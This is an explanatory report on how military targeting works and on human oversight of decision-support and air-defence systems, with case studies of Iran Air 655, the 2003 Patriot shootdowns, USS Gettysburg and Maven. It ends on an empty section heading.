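# Human and machine judgement in military targeting: oversight, identification errors and time

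## How a target is chosen, and who decides what

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, ranking the choices and matching a weapon or other means to each. A target can be a building, a vehicle, a person, an organisation or a computer network. Typically a staff of intelligence analysts, planners, weapons specialists and lawyers prepares the choice, and a commander makes it. Computers have helped with parts of this for decades, mostly by applying fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same figures. Newer systems learn patterns from large volumes of data, and armed forces now use them to find, identify and rank targets.

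A decision-support system finds, identifies, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports that one such system, the US Maven Smart System, was a key part of the fast and sustained targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran.

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these weapons from decision-support systems by how harm comes about. If an autonomous weapon misclassifies a civilian as a fighter, an attack follows unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on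 it.

A person is usually said to be "in the loop" if the system cannot attack until they approve, and "on the loop" if it acts unless they stop it. The same equipment can work both ways. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence missile, which leaves the decision to fire with the operator in manual mode but engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode. If the operator does nothing, a missile is launched only in auto-fire mode.

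A person can also be in the loop and contribute very little. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) draw on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 to argue that decision-support software is now used to identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can narrow or even exclude human involvement in legally important decisions. They object to the common view of such software as a harmless aid. Whether they are right in a given case depends on what people did at each step.

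### One depot, step by step

A hypothetical target might be a vehicle depot on the edge of a town, a walled yard with a workshop, a fuel point and about forty army lorries, two streets from a clinic. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine shared by the US services, the depot would pass through six phases: the commander's aims, target development, analysis of weapons and their effects, the commander's decision, the attack, and assessment. The phases overlap and repeat, which is why the process is called the "targeting cycle". NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2017), replaced by a new edition in 2021, gives members and partners a framework for the same work.

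Before anyone looks at the depot, the commander approves objectives that planners and analysts have drafted, such as cutting the flow of shells to the front within ten days. He or she also ranks types of target by priority, sets criteria for identifying targets and names the subordinates who may validate them. Software has its smallest role at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun judged in June 2025 that meaningful machine support for setting objectives was probably still more aspiration than practice, though wargaming software may shape objectives indirectly.

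Intelligence analysts then work from the aim to specific objects to attack. They treat the enemy's supply service as a system, break it into parts, and ask how much each part matters and how easily an attack could put it out of action. One of the factors in US doctrine is "depth", the time between the loss of a target and its effect on the enemy's output. If the front already holds three weeks of shells, destroying the depot will not help achieve a ten-day objective, however easy it is to hit. Without automation, analysts work from photographs, intercepted communications and reports, and are limited by how much they can read. Software can sort far more material and flag every yard where lorries gather. It can also flag individuals. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that mark a person as a possible target because his or her pattern of daily life correlates with that of other suspects.

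Flagging the yard is a nomination, a proposal by a person or a machine to treat something as a target. In the US process, staff then open an electronic folder and record what the target is, what it does, its exact location and which points a weapon should hit. The target may then be vetted, which means that intelligence agencies outside the commander's staff check whether the description is right. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or with possible civilian as well as military use, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander. In validation, a board or similar body checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own limits on when it may fire. Software can fill in much of the folder, but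 it can also copy one mistaken description into every later document, and a board that reads only the folder cannot independently detect the mistake.

The staff also check the no-strike list, a register of places such as schools and hospitals that must not be attacked. The clinic belongs on it. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an earlier edition of the alliance's doctrine, Germany observed that a place may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed place does not always break the law. Omissions matter more for civilians, because a clinic missing from the list is still protected by law but not by the list.

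The next step is to rank the targets. Each component of the force (air, land, sea) nominates the targets it wants attacked in a given period, and the staff merge these into one draft list, with a line drawn where the available aircraft and weapons will probably run out. A depot just below the line will probably not be attacked in that period. A target's place on the list is called its engagement priority. Planners used to debate the order in meetings, but software can now propose it. Blanchard and Bruun note that such a ranking influences which potential targets the user sees and concentrates on, so it can influence a commander's decisions even when the commander keeps full formal authority to make them.

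To choose a weapon, specialists calculate how many munitions of which type would produce the effect the commander wants. They have long used models that calculate this from the target's size, shape and hardness and the angle at which the weapon falls. Blanchard and Bruun mention a newer proposal, a chatbot advertised by a US start-up to help choose the munition for a target. It was purportedly trained on material including military doctrine and the law of war.

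Trained and certified staff estimate the civilian harm from each weapon they are considering. For the depot, they would count the houses along the wall and measure the distance to the clinic, then perhaps consider a smaller bomb or a different hour. Some commentators suggest that software could improve these estimates by mapping nearby infrastructure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that estimates of a weapon's effects hold only for the conditions the staff assumed, since minor variations can change the result. They also rule out deciding on a strike by a mechanical or numerical process alone. When the expected harm passes a set threshold, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides.

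A military lawyer advises throughout on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but does not approve the attack. The lawyer normally works from the facts in the target folder, so if the folder describes the target wrongly, even sound legal reasoning will rest on that error. Software can retrieve rules and lay out relevant facts. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that heavy reliance on computed estimates carries a risk beyond factual error, because it may displace the qualitative judgement that the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal.

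The commander then approves, rejects or changes the draft list. The depot's ranking may not reflect what the army would lose by destroying it. If the army is listening to the depot's radio, the intelligence may be worth more than destroying the lorries. Software can prepare the briefing, but a person gives the approval as long as the system is used only for decision support.

Checking continues after approval. The attacking unit plans the attack in detail, and the force has to confirm that the depot still serves the objective, that the coordinates are right and that the object there matches the folder's description. Doctrine calls this last confirmation positive identification. By then, the crew or operator normally has authority to engage if the air attack was planned. Software can track a moving target or suggest which aircraft to send.

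After the attack, analysts assess the damage to the depot, the performance of the weapon and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. Software can compare images from before and after. Mistakes at this stage affect later targeting. If analysts record a destroyed civilian garage as a destroyed depot, the staff learn nothing from the error, and the record may later be used to train a model.

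### How much time each kind of targeting leaves

All of this describes deliberate targeting, in which the staff know of the target in advance and have hours to years to vet it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead on a daily order that assigns aircraft to targets, and about five of these orders are being prepared, executed or assessed at any moment.

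Suppose instead that at two in the morning a drone camera shows thirty lorries, none of them on that night's target list, leaving the depot and stopping in an orchard. Dynamic targeting covers targets like these, which the force finds or confirms during operations and has only minutes or hours to review. The Air Force divides it into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), which may all have to be finished "in minutes". In the first three, staff detect the lorries, confirm their identity and position, and keep a sensor on them. If they lose track of the lorries, they may have to identify them again. In the fourth step, they must check the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon and obtain approval. This step can take the longest because it includes nearly all the work that deliberate targeting spreads over days.

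The Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles. Staff can plan days ahead for a lorry that follows a routine, and a building can become an urgent target overnight because of who has entered it. Some targets combine the two approaches. For an "on-call" target, staff settle the plan in advance and wait for the target to appear.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally apply the same general rigour to deliberate and dynamic targeting, but they accept that when time is short, staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the attack. Commanders also save time by delegating approval to someone closer to the operation, running steps in parallel, and deciding beforehand how much risk to accept. A single armed drone can find, identify and attack a target with a much shorter approval process, which also means fewer people who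 might notice that something is wrong. The details are hard to establish from outside because the main US manual on the subject, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

Software can increase or reduce the time available for checking targets. If it halves the hours that analysts need to find the depot, they can spend the time saved on checking the depot or on looking for the next one. Ten reviewers on a twelve-hour shift have 120 working hours in all, or three hours for each of 40 nominations. If software raises the number of nominations to 400 and the staff stays the same, they have eighteen minutes for each. Review time, the time a person has or takes to check a nomination before approving it, can therefore fall sharply without anyone ordering a shorter check, even when every target is a fixed building and the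 targeting is formally deliberate. The Air Force has a related concern that staff absorbed in the daily rhythm may lose sight of the objective and slide into "blind target servicing".

### Two ways to be wrong

Target discrimination means telling lawful targets from civilians, civilian objects and friendly forces. It can fail in two ways. A false positive is a person or object wrongly identified as a lawful target, such as a bus garage that the staff list as the depot. A false negative is a real target or threat that is missed.

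A model that sorts images usually gives each one a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which the yard in an image counts as a probable depot. The invented figures below are for one model and one sensor applied to 1,000 yards, of which 100 are military depots and 900 are civilian.

| Score needed to flag a yard | Depots flagged | Depots missed (false negatives) | Civilian yards flagged (false positives) | Civilian share of all flagged yards |
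|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 180 | 65% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 45 | 36% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 9 | 15% |

Reducing one of the two errors increases the other because the scores of depots and civilian yards overlap. Some civilian yards are full of large green lorries and score high, while some depots are camouflaged and score low. Raising the threshold therefore removes some depots from the flagged group along with the civilian yards. The force can reduce both errors at once only if it separates the two groups better, with a sharper sensor, a better model, or another kind of evidence, such as an agent's report about who drives the lorries.

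Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and a model cannot make that judgement. A missile with a chemical warhead justifies more haste than forty lorries do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that in a major campaign a commander may accept more risk to civilians to strike weapons of mass destruction quickly, while a limited operation may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

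The last column of the table also depends on how rare real targets are. Suppose the same model, at the middle setting, examines a region with only 10 depots among 1,000 yards. It still finds 80 per cent of the depots (8) and flags 5 per cent of the civilian yards (about 50). Roughly 86 per cent of the flagged yards are civilian, so an accuracy figure from a test with many real targets is a poor guide to how the model will perform where real targets are rare.

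Human review is supposed to catch the remaining false positives. If reviewers reject four out of five, the 45 civilian yards in the middle row fall to 9. If they approve whatever the system flags, all 45 stay. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Reviewers can also show algorithm aversion, rejecting the machine's advice when it is right, which removes real depots from the list. Some errors don't appear in any score. For example, the model may correctly recognise a depot in a photograph from last year, but the army has since left and the town has turned the yard into a market.

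### What "self-learning" covers

A self-learning system's behaviour comes from data and changes when the system is retrained or updated, including after it enters service. The term covers three different arrangements.

Engineers may train a model once, on a fixed collection of images, and then deliver it. The model does not learn in use, so the same photograph gets the same score in June as in January, even if the enemy has repainted its lorries in between. Engineers may instead retrain the model periodically on new images and corrections, ideally testing each new version before sending it out. Its behaviour then changes only when a new version arrives, and each version can have its own test record. A third option is a model that updates in use, so that each "yes" or "no" from an analyst changes the scores it gives to later images. Such a model could adapt within days, but last month's test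 results would no longer describe its performance. If hurried analysts approved nearly everything, their approvals would also reinforce its mistakes.

Published descriptions seldom give enough detail to show which arrangement a fielded system follows, though one of the first two would be a natural assumption because armed forces like to test equipment before they issue it. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed Maven and the systems reported in Ukraine and Gaza, and found it often difficult to identify the exact technologies inside them. The label "self-learning" is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a system changes itself during a war.

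### Three legal duties

Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker has three duties that matter at almost every step above. The main treaty that sets them out is the first Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept the core of these duties as customary law.

The principle of distinction requires that attacks be directed only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A building becomes a military objective by contributing to military action. A bus garage where the army repairs its lorries can therefore qualify, but it normally stops qualifying once the army has left for good.

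Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It applies even when the target is lawful. There is no formula for comparing harm to patients in a clinic with the military advantage of destroying lorries in a depot, so somebody has to weigh one against the other.

The law on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Feasibility depends on the circumstances, including the time available, so the difference between three hours and eighteen minutes matters legally.

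These duties fall on people because the law binds people and the states they serve. A model cannot stand trial, as an officer can, or owe reparation, as a state can. Deciding what is "excessive" or "feasible" also requires judgement about a particular situation, and a casualty estimate or probability score is only evidence for that judgement. Blanchard and Bruun acknowledge that it remains an open question how far a person may rely on such evidence and still fulfil the duty. US and international rules on human judgement answer only part of that question.

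Any case in which software helped to prepare an attack therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the review was real, meaning that the reviewer had evidence besides the machine's own output, the authority to refuse, and a practical chance to use that authority. The second is what caused the misidentification, whether a sensor, a model, an old record or a person who misread a correct display. The third is whether the pace removed a check that would have caught the error, or whether the error would have survived a week of review.

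## Two air-defence errors: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence usually leaves less time than any other kind of targeting, because the target may be a weapon already on its way. Two cases from before armed forces used machine learning in air defence show how people and automated equipment can go wrong within minutes. In July 1988 the crew of a US cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner after getting its height and transponder code wrong, although the ship's computers held accurate figures for both. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US crews of the Patriot air-defence missile shot down two friendly jets because the Patriot computers had wrongly classified them as incoming missiles.

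### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles so that one crew can track and attack many aircraft at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, two missiles from Vincennes hit the Airbus and killed all of the roughly 290 people on board.

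The Aegis system recorded its data second by second, along with many of the buttons operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US inquiry, could therefore compare what the crew remembered with what their consoles had displayed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his findings and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed them.

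Much of the case concerns transponders, which answer a radio query with a code so that others can tell friend from foe. The codes come in numbered modes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles struck. US intelligence had linked Mode II code 1100 to Iranian F-14 fighters. The table gives local times at Bandar Abbas and distances from Vincennes in nautical miles.

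| Time | Distance | Height recorded by Aegis | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 ft | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator announces a Mode II code and a possible F-14; another tags the track as an F-14 on a large screen |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
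| 10:22 | 22 | 9,200 ft | The aircraft reaches 20 miles soon afterwards, and the captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reports that the aircraft is descending reach the captain later in this minute |
| 10:24:05 | 12 | about 12,400 ft | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

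The aircraft climbed throughout and stayed inside its assigned 20-mile-wide air corridor. It flew three or four miles from the centre line, which Captain Will Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, thought unusual for an airliner.

### How an airliner became a diving fighter

The F-14 label came from a secondary display. The operator who checked transponder codes used a device that queried aircraft at a distance he set, and that distance did not update as the selected aircraft moved. He selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew towards the ship, the device kept querying the airfield. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The operator read Mode II code 1100 and took it for the airliner's reply, but the main Aegis computer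 never recorded a Mode II code for Flight 655.

The crew tried to rule out an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor found no matching flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai kept different times, and Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. The crew also sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. Fogarty thought that the pilots, busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres, were probably not listening to the civil distress frequency. Even if they were, they might not have realised that the warnings were for them, because the crew addressed an "unknown aircraft" at a stated course and speed, and other pilots in the area could not easily tell which aircraft the crew meant.

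The reports of descent are harder to explain. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the ship's tactical information coordinator began announcing over an internal voice circuit that it was losing height. He repeated the warning at every gap in the traffic and was shouting by the end. His own console would have shown the height rising. Fogarty suggested that he might have read out only the distance, which was falling, and been misheard as giving heights, or that he might have confused the two figures himself. Navy medical specialists offered another explanation, which they called "scenario fulfillment". In their account, he was sure that an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously fitted the data to that belief.

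Three other crew members supported him, but General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry, did not treat this as independent confirmation. People's memories of the altitude were also unreliable. Several recalled a height of about 7,800 feet just before or during the launch. Fogarty matched one such figure to 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

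Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* quotes an account that gives a different cause. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474 and then adopted 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had assigned to it. In this account, Rogers asked about 4474, which by then belonged to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. If so, the captain received correct information about the wrong aircraft, and much of the error came from a confusing numbering system.

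Parts of this story match the official timeline. The British destroyer HMS Manchester transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on Vincennes briefly selected that track, which was moving at 448 knots. But the US Department of Defense timeline contains no such question from Rogers. Fogarty also found that the data link never gave the same number to two aircraft at once during the relevant period, and he ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the link. That finding does not entirely rule out a person using an out-of-date number, but without evidence that Rogers asked the question, the explanation remains a conjecture.

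### Who could have caught the mistake

Several people could have checked the reports. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, but had also assigned him to relay reports by radio to the regional commander, which left him less able to assess the aircraft himself. Crist found that a glance at the console in front of this officer would have shown the height increasing. The officer did not look, and later told investigators that he had had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him.

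Rogers was directing the fight with the gunboats, so he relied on that officer. His large screen could not show an aircraft's height in real time. One gun had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks. The regional commander, who agreed to the engagement over the radio, had no usable live data link and could not check the identification in the time available. Two commanders and an adviser therefore approved or recommended the attack based on the same spoken reports.

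At 10:21 one officer saw the aircraft climbing slowly, jumped up and said, correctly, that it might be a commercial flight. Captain Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. A minute later Rogers used his authority to refuse his adviser's request to fire at 20 miles, because the ship had detected no radar emissions of the kind an attacking fighter might make. But the officer's correction remained only a suggestion, while the screen labelled the aircraft "F-14".

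The time Rogers had to decide depends on where the count begins. Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from first detection to the decision. Fogarty counted about three minutes and 40 seconds from when Rogers learned of a possible threat. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute for the actual decision, as the aircraft neared ten miles. The first report of descent probably reached Rogers 20 to 30 seconds before he decided.

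### Did Aegis identify a civilian airliner?

Some later writers describe the case as people overruling a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, which researchers also measure in laboratory experiments.

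The official investigation records no such identification. Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this remained a human judgement. The track's identity in the computer was wrong. Under a standing order, crews labelled every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and an operator then entered this one as an F-14.

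Aegis correctly measured a climbing aircraft that was flying at an airliner's speed and sending a Mode III code. A careful reader might have inferred an airliner from these measurements, but they did not prove it. Fogarty called Mode III the least reliable code for identification because any aircraft can send it, and Iranian military aircraft had been seen using it and following civil air routes. Aegis gave the crew no advice to reject. In one respect they trusted equipment too readily, since they based an identification on a single reply from a device still set to the airfield's location after the aircraft had left.

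The later version may be partly based on one of Fogarty's opinions. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computer system.

Crowe argued that without the Mode II reply, the track would still have been an unidentified aircraft, presumed hostile, coming from a military airfield towards a ship in battle. Even at 13,000 feet, he said, it could have attacked within the next nine miles. He thought it unlikely that the false report of descent was decisive, but Crist, who reviewed the findings before him, thought it might have been pivotal.

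Events aboard USS Sides give some support to Crist's view. The frigate was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft, with similar data but no report that it was diving. Two of the crew judged the aircraft to be a regular civil flight and recalled telling a senior officer, who did not remember hearing this. By 10:23 the captain had decided that it was no threat to his ship, based on its course, the absence of radar emissions, past experience and the F-14's capabilities against ships, and he turned his attention elsewhere. The comparison is limited, because the airliner was not flying straight at Sides and Sides was not exchanging fire with gunboats.

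The errors persisted after the attack. Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14, and a later message from the ship repeated the false information about the aircraft's height, descent and Mode II code. Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted this. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by US personnel. Crist's endorsement had reported an administrative censure of one person, and the US Department of Defense published the Secretary of Defense's order withdrawing the censure.

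### A Tornado classified as a missile

Patriot can shoot down ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, three days into the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi missiles when a British Tornado began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for the crew. They queried the track for a friendly transponder code, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

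The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry. Patriot's computer classified a track as an anti-radiation missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its programmers had based these criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

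The crew were in the loop, because they launched the missile themselves, but their check added little. The missing transponder reply was already one of the reasons for the classification, so a second unanswered query was not separate evidence for it.

The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew communicated with battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They therefore had little independent evidence and lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them. The board thought a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

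The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises focused on generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew followed the self-defence rules, which allowed them to fire at an apparent anti-radiation missile, but the board criticised those rules as too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

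Ground crew tested the Tornado transponder's encrypted code, known as Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. The board found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the flight. The most likely cause of the transponder fault was a power supply failure, and some failures of that kind did not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying without a working transponder, but the crew could follow them only if they knew about the fault. The published route back to base also took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

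A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the attack. The battery could query Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but their importance is doubtful if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, because the Tornado would then not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

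British and American officials agreed on the main events but stressed different things. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, and found no negligence and that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the board's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The board listed eight contributory factors, six of which did not concern the aircraft's equipment or its crew's instructions. The Register (2004) described the operators as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, they were fully trained, but the content of their training was at fault. This finding is more troubling because more of the same training would not have helped.

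### The second shootdown and the search for a pattern

On 2 April 2003 Patriot missiles struck a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, while he was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. US Central Command's investigation, released in December 2004, found that the Patriot system had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. This was the second time in two weeks that a Patriot system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat, though it had classified the earlier aircraft as a different kind of threat.

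The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in January 2005. The board found that Mode 4 had performed poorly and that earlier exercises had shown the same weakness. It criticised the poor exchange of information between air-defence units. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than the war the crews fought. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

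This mattered because there were so many friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If Patriot had wrongly classified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would still have produced about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real missiles engaged. This is only an illustration, because not every sortie passed within range of a battery. But real missiles were even rarer here than the military depots in the earlier example, and crews who have practised mainly against real attacks will not expect so many false alarms.

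### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Such errors have continued with later equipment. On 22 December 2024 USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18, which escaped. The Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking US ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

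The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The investigators criticised the lack of joint training between Gettysburg and the rest of the carrier's group, and found that people on the cruiser had not challenged the mistaken picture forcefully enough. They concluded that the captain was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him.

As in the Tornado case, the defenders mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. The failure to correct the error was more like that on Vincennes, because the person with authority to fire did not receive, or was not persuaded by, information that contradicted the identification. The captains fared differently. Fogarty had accepted that Rogers acted prudently on what his crew told him, while the later investigators judged the other captain's decision by what he could have known. Under that stricter test, the readings on the Vincennes consoles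 would have counted for more.

### What waiting can cost

Defenders of fast, automated air defence point out that failing to identify a real attacker also kills people. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired at the aircraft. The US Department of Defense then revised its rules to make clear that captains could respond before being shot at. One instruction in force when Vincennes arrived read: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

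In February 1991, a software timing error stopped a Patriot battery from tracking an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 US soldiers. A procedure that required crews to be certain before firing would also let missiles through whenever certainty came too late.

A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, A the number of people it would kill if the defenders held fire, and F the number who would die if they fired on a friendly or civilian aircraft by mistake. If firing always stops an attack and deaths are all that count, firing costs fewer expected lives when:

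p × A > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (A + F)

For a jet with a crew of two approaching a battery where a missile might kill ten people, the threshold is 2/12, or about 17 per cent. For an airliner with 290 people approaching a ship that might lose 37, as Stark did, it is 290/327, or about 89 per cent. A doctrine of firing early can therefore be reasonable when the aircraft hit by mistake would be a two-person jet, but reckless when it would be an airliner. A captain who has already accepted that the aircraft is a fighter will put the probability that it is hostile close to 100 per cent and never weigh the possible losses, so the identification matters much more than the final order.

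The formula also leaves out anything a defender might learn by waiting. Waiting would probably have helped a great deal in the Tornado's case, because the aircraft's path was about to change in a way that would have altered its classification. If the track had been a missile, waiting would have endangered the crew and their radar, which were its apparent target. The board's case for delay is strong mainly because Iraq posed a narrower threat than the one the computer's criteria were designed for.

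Rogers had less time to decide. The aircraft was covering about six miles a minute. It was already within the 13-mile range of Iran's Maverick missiles, and his own missiles became less effective inside ten miles. Another minute would have brought it from ten miles to less than four, but reading its height from a console would have taken a few seconds. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing height on the large screens, and Crowe wanted the most important data there so that a captain would not have to look between displays.

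## The Maven Smart System: fewer staff, more targets, less time for each

Admiral Crowe wanted a captain's most important data in one place, and the Maven Smart System does something similar for whole campaigns. It brings drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports onto one map, marks possible targets, and lets staff order an attack from the same screen.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The programme includes both models that detect objects in images and the Maven Smart System, usually just called "Maven", the software in which staff see those detections and act on them.

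James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of them use it for other work, so the number of users does not show how many people check targets. The Marine Corps, which opened Maven to all its units in October 2026, also uses it to file routine situation reports, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

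### From a camera to a strike order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the software in some detail. It draws on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

Maven first combines data from many sources. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 of them, many in incompatible formats. Analysts had previously switched between separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that staff had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

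Computer-vision models then search the video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are supposed to confirm or correct the labels. Even a correct label may be of little help in judging whether an attack would be lawful. For example, a model can recognise forty lorries in a yard without establishing that they belong to the army. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson said that at an early stage Microsoft, one of the suppliers of detection models, found finer categories too hard and settled for two, "people" and "vehicles". The object sometimes covered only three pixels. A model that labels someone only as a "person" cannot help anyone tell a fighter from a civilian, or an adult from a child. Manson added that the models have since improved.

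The detections appear on the map as dots, each with coordinates, elevation and a description that includes whether the object is friendly or hostile. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, notes that Maven adjusts the display and the available data to each user's role and security clearance. This lets allies share the system, but an analyst and the officer who approves the attack may see different evidence.

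When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could attack it. The user can compare the time each would need, its distance and its fuel, then choose one, order the strike and watch the result. For artillery, Maven sends the target data and the fire order to the Army's existing control system once a person approves. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Automating those transfers removes chances to mistype a coordinate, but also chances for another person to notice that something is wrong.

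### What Claude is known to have done

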